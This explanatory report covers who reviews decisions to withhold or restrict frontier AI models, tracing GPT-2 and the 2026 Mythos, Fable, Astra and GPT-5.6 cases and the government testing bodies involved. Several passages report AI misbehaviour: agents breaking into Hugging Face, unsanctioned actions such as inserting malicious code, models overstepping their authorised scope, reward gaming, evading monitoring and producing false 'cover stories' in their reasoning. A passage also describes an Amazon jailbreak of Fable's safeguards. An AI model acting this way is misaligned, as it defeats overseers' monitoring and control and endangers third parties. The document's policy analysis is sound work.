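# Independent review of decisions to withhold or restrict frontier AI models

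## What an access decision is and what reviewing it involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer, the company that trains it, normally decides who may use it and on what terms. This choice is an access decision. The developer can release the model to everyone, withhold it, offer it to chosen users, or withdraw it after release, and a government can sometimes compel the developer's choice. An access decision that denies some or all outsiders a model or one of its capabilities is a restriction.

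In 2026, AI developers and the US government restricted several of the most capable models, mainly because those models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. No independent body examined whether the restrictions were justified. A reviewer is a person or institution assigned to judge a decision that someone else made. Government institutes, licensing panels, ethics boards, auditors, company-created boards, courts and ombudsmen could all fill this role.

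### The forms a restriction takes

The bluntest access decision is withholding, in which a developer trains a model and gives nobody outside access to it. This requires no one else's cooperation, because the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are on the developer's own servers. A government could have the same effect by forbidding a release.

A developer can also limit a model to vetted users. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls this gating, a selection process meant to block high-risk or out-of-scope uses. Anthropic gated Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, in April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself chose the organisations that got access, and that all twelve launch partners had their headquarters in the United States. Companies controlled from China or Russia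 were ineligible because an older rule barred them from every Anthropic model. A standing eligibility rule can therefore exclude users just as a launch decision can. Gating works best while the model stays on the developer's servers. Once vetted users have a downloadable copy, they can pass it on, and the developer has no reliable way to detect this.

Disabling some capabilities is a narrower measure. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would release its model Astra but keep the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The line between disabling a capability and filtering requests is blurry, because most public models refuse some requests and a broad enough safety filter in effect removes a capability for legitimate users.

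Suspension takes a model away from people who already have access to it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls that remain after release for frontier models that stay under the developer's control: monitoring, throttling, revoking access, patching and retiring the model. A developer can use these on its own initiative, but a government usually has to order the developer to do so, and the suspension can affect more people than the order covers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for all customers in order to comply.

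### GPT-2: a developer decides alone

OpenAI withheld a language model as early as February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size). The company feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a technical paper and a version with 124 million parameters, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI described the choice as an experiment and conceded that the company was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

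By May OpenAI was calling its approach staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions over time and pausing to study the effects of each. It released a 355-million-parameter version that month, a 774-million one in August and the full model in November. The factors OpenAI said it had weighed before the May release included how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others would replicate the model, signs of real-world use, demand for beneficial uses, and expert opinion. These were sensible factors, but OpenAI attached no thresholds to them, so an outsider had no standard by which to show that the decision was wrong.

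Reactions to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model were mixed. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) recorded support for the decision and open criticism from prominent researchers, including a suggestion that withholding the model was futile or a way to create hype. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to its hinting at dangers without backing them up.

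OpenAI did give outside groups at four universities and institutes access to the model, and they studied its misuse, its biases and the detection of its output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reproduced a summary of the access agreement. A partner had to give OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. The people best placed to say that OpenAI had overstated the danger therefore needed its permission to publish.

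Nine months after OpenAI restricted the model, Solaiman and colleagues reported minimal evidence of misuse. The model may never have been very dangerous, in which case the restriction held researchers back for most of a year without benefit, or the delay may have helped by giving others time to prepare. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and acknowledged that state-level actors are much harder to monitor. Meanwhile, a group at Brown University had published a similar model, after which OpenAI's restriction could have delayed few people with the skill to run a copy. Nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for determining which explanation was correct.

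### Evaluation, audit, prior approval and review

Developers often cite outside testing to defend a restriction. Testing is valuable, but it is different from review, as are auditing and licensing.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves. Mosk cites one in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models on building working exploits for software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model and 40.7 for OpenAI's. A gap this large is good evidence that the model was different in kind from what the public had, but a score can't establish whether a dozen American organisations should have had it first.

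*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party assessment of a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, together with verification of the developer's safety and security claims, both based on non-public information. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of the company's Preparedness Framework. An auditor could check whether OpenAI had applied the framework correctly, but a clean result would not show whether the framework sets the threshold at the right level or treats the people it excludes fairly.

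Under prior approval, an authority has to agree to a release before it can go ahead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes an early step of this kind for research, in which high-risk organisations would submit their results to a verification authority before publication. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that China already requires public AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise people to complete security assessments and algorithm filings. If an authority refuses approval, it has itself decided to restrict access, and someone else would have to review that decision.

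Reviewers examine an access decision that somebody has already made and ask whether the reasons and evidence justified it. A scheme in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) separates deciding from reviewing. When researchers want to withhold a dangerous result, a committee that includes the principal investigator and two kinds of outsider decides on the restriction and completes a signed template. The template covers who could misuse the result, how much harm is plausible, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough instead, what level of disclosure applies, and when to revisit the decision. If someone contests the restriction, a second committee reviews it. Only half of that committee must be new to the case, so the other half may be reviewing their own decision.

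### Why outsiders want a review

The evidence of danger is usually secret. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Such secrecy can be proper, because a detailed account of what a model can break would help others break it. Governments also withhold evidence. Anthropic complained that the letter ordering the June suspension contained no specific details of the security concern, so even the company bound by the order had to guess at the reasons for it. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel points out that a US executive order issued that June uses a classified threshold to select models for early government access.

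The decision-maker may also profit from the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported on the day OpenAI announced the limits on Astra that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. Commey argues more generally that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income, hold on users, supply of usage data and control over what others build on the model, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Hurel adds a political benefit, since being named a trusted partner by the government helps a company win contracts.

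None of this shows that any restriction was a pretext, but a company's conduct reveals little about its motives. A company that feared its model would announce a grave danger, publish few details and give access to a short list of large, well-secured organisations, and so would a company that wanted to sell exclusivity. Whittlestone and Ovadya recognised this problem in 2019 and called for established processes so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. A credible process would also help sincere developers, who currently cannot prove their sincerity without publishing what they want to protect.

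### The two errors and who pays for them

A decision-maker can restrict a model without good reason, or release one that it should have held back.

Needless restriction harms people who are denied access. Mosk found that firms with access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it. Independent researchers, who earn part of their living from the bounties companies pay for reported flaws, had to compete with the firms that had access. Researchers who had previously worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Whole regions can also be excluded. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) found no African entity in the Mythos programme and noted that no policy adopted by an African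 government could change that. Disabling a model's capabilities also harms some of its users. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that its staff finished the analysis on a downloadable model that they ran themselves.

The Mythos restriction may still have been justified despite these drawbacks. Mosk also found that, relative to Chinese firms, the share of the admitted firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. This is encouraging for the policy, but he compared firms that had the model with firms that didn't, so his result cannot show what would have happened if everyone had received the model at once.

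The harm from wrongly releasing a model falls on third parties, such as a hospital whose records a criminal encrypts or the customers of a bank that an attacker has broken into. A developer can revoke access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

Which error is likelier in a given case depends on whom a restriction actually delays. Commey assumes that each group shut out of a model finds an adequate substitute, by theft, purchase or a rival's release, at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth *q* to that group, releasing it today raises the group's expected capability after *t* years by *q*·e^(−λt). Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders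 would still have no substitute, so a release would add more, on average, to the defenders. Unskilled attackers with no other route have a λ near zero and would gain almost the full *q*, which may be enough to reverse that result. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation is still useful because it turns the vague claim that restriction "buys time" into quantities a reviewer could demand.

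The developer bears only part of the harm from either error. Commey writes the developer's private aim as profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the developer bears. When χ is small, the developer will tend to choose whatever is most profitable. That may be too much restriction if customers will pay for exclusivity, or too much release if the company wants its model to become the standard that others build on.

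A bad release, which produces an incident with a date and a victim, is also easier to notice than a needless restriction, which leaves flaws undiscovered and products unbuilt. Any reviewer that worries about its own reputation will therefore be inclined to leave restrictions in place.

### How to judge a reviewer

RUSI's commentary asks who sets the tiers of access, what published criteria they use, and what recourse is open to those denied access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks what any outside checker sees, whether it is independent of the organisation it checks, and what happens when the two disagree. These questions and the problems above lead to six questions that apply to every kind of reviewer.

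- Who appoints it, and who pays it? A reviewer that depends on the developer or on politicians for its budget may come to serve them instead of its mandate, a condition known as capture.
- What does it know? Judging a claim about exploits takes people who can read exploit code. Judging who deserves access takes quite different knowledge, of markets, of law and of the needs of the people outside.
- What may it see? With the press release alone, a reviewer can check whether the story hangs together and little more. It needs the test results, the reasons the decision-maker recorded at the time and, in some cases, the model.
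- What can it order? Some reviewers can only recommend. Others can make a binding decision, which the decision-maker must carry out. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, and their proposals concern the power to say no. Reviewing a restriction calls for the opposite power as well: to tell a company or a government that it must let someone in. That is a more awkward thing to grant, since it could mean compelling a company to supply a product that it believes to be dangerous.
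- How fast does it act? The June suspension began on the 12th, and by the 30th Anthropic had notice that the Commerce Department had lifted it, in a message that Willison (2026) reposted. A reviewer with a month to decide would have ruled on a dead question. Much therefore hangs on the default rule, which settles what happens to access if the deadline passes without a decision.
- Who may bring a case? The obvious complainants are users whom a developer has turned away or cut off, and people whom a release puts at risk. But a complainant has to know enough to complain. When Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to roughly 150 more organisations in June 2026 it did not disclose their names, as Mosk notes, so a company left outside could not easily tell whether its competitors had got in.

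## The access decisions of 2026 and who checked them

AI developers decided on their own to impose the first restrictions of 2026. By the end of June, the US government was also deciding who could use the strongest American models, once through a legal order and otherwise through requests.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview and gave it to a small group of companies and agencies under Project Glasswing. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia among the first group. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that members were to repair flaws in their own systems and browsers. Anthropic kept the model from everyone else because it thought a public release would endanger critical infrastructure.

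The evidence came from Anthropic, which said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company published a detailed system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) and briefed the government. Bloomberg Government's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised this as public-spirited. Anthropic's disclosures went further than OpenAI's had with GPT-2, but they gave nobody outside Anthropic a say in the decision.

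Later results bore out the claim that Mythos was good at finding flaws. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, though most were not working exploits and maintainers had patched only 97.

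It is less clear how far Mythos was ahead of models already on sale. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested models on a simulated multi-step cyberattack. According to Krikorian, Mythos Preview completed it in three tries out of ten and OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 in two. Ten tries are too few to show which model is better. The American exploit-building test had shown a much wider gap, so a reviewer would have had to ask which test was closer to what attackers do.

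### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI had a written criterion for limiting GPT-6 Astra's cyber features, the "Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It slowed the release in August because it could not rule out that the model met the threshold, then released the model in September with the limits in place. Outsiders could at least ask whether OpenAI had followed its own rule, whereas it had no written rule for withholding GPT-2.

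Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was also better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, which makes it harder to know what the model is doing. OpenAI still decided to release it, with restrictions. That decision may have been reasonable, but a reviewer who examined only the cyber limits would not have assessed it.

The laboratories had new reasons to worry about controlling their models. During testing in July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face. A source told Axios that the break-in had changed how the laboratories thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The UK institute had also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most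 of the 19 involved Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview.

Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters (2026) relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This reason differs from the one for the Astra limits, which concerned what users might do with the model. To judge the decision to shelve it, a reviewer would need to know how often the model overstepped, in what tasks, and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself.

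### Models that stay inside the companies

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in August a "Model 2" that it had no plans to offer to outsiders. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily, alongside Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains with no intention of releasing. By that account, the decision had nothing to do with danger, and Anthropic had no restriction to justify.

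*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely, and that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. People in and around both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

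Her sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at gaming the reward, including by getting round safety guardrails. Second, developers monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write out before acting. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or produced a false "cover story", so the monitoring could miss the behaviour it was meant to catch.

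The report has too many sources to be easily dismissed as one employee's grievance. But the sources were anonymous, and they described beliefs and debates without naming a model that either company had formally decided never to release. Some researchers and employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost.

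In its reply, Anthropic identifies a gap in any review that begins with a release decision. A company can take on the risks of a model it withholds, and benefit from it, while outsiders have no access decision to contest. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old.

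### The White House objects to a longer list

The government first intervened over Glasswing. In late April Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that White House officials told the company they opposed this over security and computing capacity. Anthropic responded in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about admitting more organisations were continuing.

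The public knows of the objection through press reports and an unnamed official. A shortage of computing power is also an odd reason for a government to deny a company's customers access, unless it feared losing its own share of that computing power. If the government had published its objection, it would have had to explain this reason. Anthropic later announced its larger June expansion, which was to reach more than 15 countries.

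### The order of 12 June

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in litigation. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary scheme for developers to show models to the government before release.

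A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners.

On 11 June Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a scheduled call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every laboratory's frontier models.

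The next day, a Friday, Anthropic got 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had not previously heard of a national-security threat, a source familiar with the company told Fortune for *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. A White House official quoted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gave a different account, calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

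Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 that afternoon. In it, Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Lawyers still dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

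Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the beneficiaries as major US firms and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners but kept the right to adjust the requirements, as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported.

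Published accounts differ on whether the shutdown lasted 18 or 19 days. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that date for the legal change and gives 1 July for the return of Fable 5 to users. The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and the public regained access a day later.

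According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls still limited Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. It also recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security problems itself, to tell the government about malicious use and to work with it on later models. A privately negotiated arrangement had replaced the licence requirement, which gives an excluded company even less to appeal against.

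### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side in public. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or pull the model. He also said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald).

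This argument has some merit because Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, and Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general use. If members of the public could remove Fable's safeguards, they would have access to Mythos.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing unusual. In later tests, the company found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order removed only capabilities that attackers could get elsewhere. Anthropic added that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling every model that has one would stop nearly all releases.

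More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter. Their support is meaningful evidence on the technical point, although some signatories had an interest in the outcome. One, for example, worked at Nvidia, which had been a Glasswing partner from the start.

Anthropic and officials agreed that the bypass worked but disagreed about how much it gave access to. Anthropic maintained that the technique reached no capability unique to Mythos, while officials maintained that it reached all of them. Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained, but not how much more a skilled attacker could have obtained with the same technique. An outside tester with the Amazon report and access to both models could have checked these claims directly. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, was also incomplete. It described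 a demonstration that identified minor flaws, and Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until its account of 30 June.

A reviewer could resolve the other disagreement, over whether Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, without technical skill, but would need the messages and the notes of Friday's calls.

### What was tested, and when

Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. It is less certain what the government concluded. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had not objected to the release (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026), while Anthropic claimed explicit approval in another Axios article, *They screwed us*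 (2026). Not objecting is weaker than approving, and both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

The order came only about a day after Amazon's warning. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), elsewhere in the department, but did not describe any test of Amazon's technique. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, because a letter of this kind, unlike a licence decision, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. In late July, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) still listed third-party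 validation of the jailbreak among the unknowns.

The known evidence from before the order consists of pre-launch tests, which Anthropic says went well, and one company's report of a bypass. Kessler's assessment may have been sound, but he asked Congress to accept it on trust.

Before the withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to his department's evaluation of the risks that the models "now" presented, which implies that the fix had changed those risks.

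If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown, though good safeguards can still have one serious flaw. The public knows CAISI's verdict only through the company that benefited from it. Krikorian writes that the administration had told its testing unit to stop publishing while the order was carried out. Even a full CAISI report would not have been an independent review, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

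### GPT-5.6

Fable was still offline when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration built a framework for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June, along with a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

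OpenAI complied the next day, releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman publicly called the change "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this made government approval a formal step before public release.

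The delay was reportedly due to the unfinished framework, and the offices did not have to prove that GPT-5.6 was dangerous. They also did not need to claim any legal power, because OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that even Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, now warned that restricting access to the best American models risked undercutting the president's strategy.

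In July, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, reportedly began to need government approval for the partner organisations they admitted. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. The White House called participation voluntary. If the sources are right, an organisation that isn't admitted can't easily tell whether the company or the government turned it down, or which of them to ask for a reason.

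| Decision (2026) | Who decided | Reason and evidence given | Scrutiny of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for chosen partners, April | Anthropic | Danger to critical infrastructure; company's own findings | No independent review; government briefed |
| Objection to adding about 70 organisations, April | White House | Security and computing capacity | None known |
| Licence order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | Commerce Department | Jailbreak report; fear of foreign military use | Questions in Congress; safeguard tests by CAISI, part of the same department |
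| GPT-5.6 limited to partners, June–July | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Government testing framework unfinished | None known |
| Astra's advanced cyber features for a few testers, September | OpenAI | "Critical" threshold; internal evaluations and expert assessments | No independent review |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | OpenAI | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | No independent review |

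## Government AI institutes as reviewers

Several governments run institutes whose technical staff test frontier models. The best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Both employ people who can judge claims about exploits, and neither sells AI models, so they seem well suited to reviewing access decisions. But they test only what developers choose to show them, and they cannot order a developer to release or withhold a model.

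In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a second American testing scheme and gave the main role to security agencies instead of CAISI. The European Union has gone further than either country by letting its executive, the European Commission, force a model off the market.

### CAISI

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency inside the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI early in Trump's second term. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

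CAISI gets access to a model when its developer agrees to share it. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements. CAISI tests models before release, largely for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. As a civilian body, it could also share its findings with the public and other researchers.

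No law requires developers or the rest of government to act on those findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the June order against Anthropic and the delay to GPT-5.6. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly gave or received a briefing on what the Anthropic model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before the shutdown. By Transformer's account, the tests had little effect, and the outcome depended on advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competing to influence the president. Commerce's export-control chief later pointed Congress to CAISI. If Transformer is right, CAISI had relevant evidence, but officials did not base the decision on it.

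The US centre, CAISI, is small for its task. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer instead reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If CAISI receives $10 million, the two funding ratios imply a British budget of roughly $60 million to $80 million.

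CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer reports that some attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

In June CAISI stopped publishing its assessments. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, published by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing while agencies implemented the new executive order. The halt itself is better established than the reason for it. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, and the Associated Press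 found in November that CAISI was still not publishing. By then the reported reason no longer fitted well, because the White House had announced three months earlier that the framework required by the order was complete.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to its ministers. Like CAISI, it depends on developers for access to unreleased models and has no regulatory powers.

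The British institute has a stronger public record than CAISI. Transformer points out that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers choose what goes into these documents and CAISI may have reported flaws privately. Still, the British staff evidently had enough access to find real problems. They have also documented model behavior that embarrassed developers, such as unsanctioned actions in cyber tests.

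Government officials listen to the institute partly because of its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes evidence to regulators. These connections would be a handicap if a British minister restricted a model, because the prime minister's adviser would be helping to judge the government's own decision.

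The institute would also find it difficult to review American decisions because it relies on the willing cooperation of American companies, which the US government can block. As written, the June licence requirement for foreign nationals covered the institute's British staff.

The institute can publish evidence outside the control of the developer and the US government. In its cyberattack test, Mythos Preview performed much closer to models already on sale than it had in CAISI's test, but neither institute was responsible for reconciling the two results and deciding whether Anthropic's restriction still made sense.

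### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump had called off an earlier signing of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to build a testing scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August.

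The agencies' first task was to develop classified benchmarks for a model's advanced cyber capabilities. These benchmarks set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether a model qualifies, but must first consult several other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

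The remaining steps are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government can then choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early.

The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) are responsible for this scheme. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). CAISI does not appear in the text. According to the Hindustan Times, some officials thought Trump had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

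As worded, the 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe it as a period before the model's release. In a gated launch such as Mythos Preview, the government would therefore get access before the first outside companies, and the public might wait much longer. The word "other" also suggests that the drafters regarded the government as one of the partners, which is an unusual position for a reviewer.

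The order has no step at which anyone approves or refuses a release. Section 3(c) bars officials from treating the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no enforceable rights, so neither a developer that disputes a designation nor a company that officials leave off the list of trusted partners can sue under it.

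A voluntary scheme can still be hard to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in the subtitle of *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), called the scheme a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". De Mooy argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the government has no statutory power to make developers hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, but that companies probably expect resisting to be worse for them than complying. OpenAI complied over GPT-5.6 soon after the order against Anthropic, which fits her explanation.

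### What became of the framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. The White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

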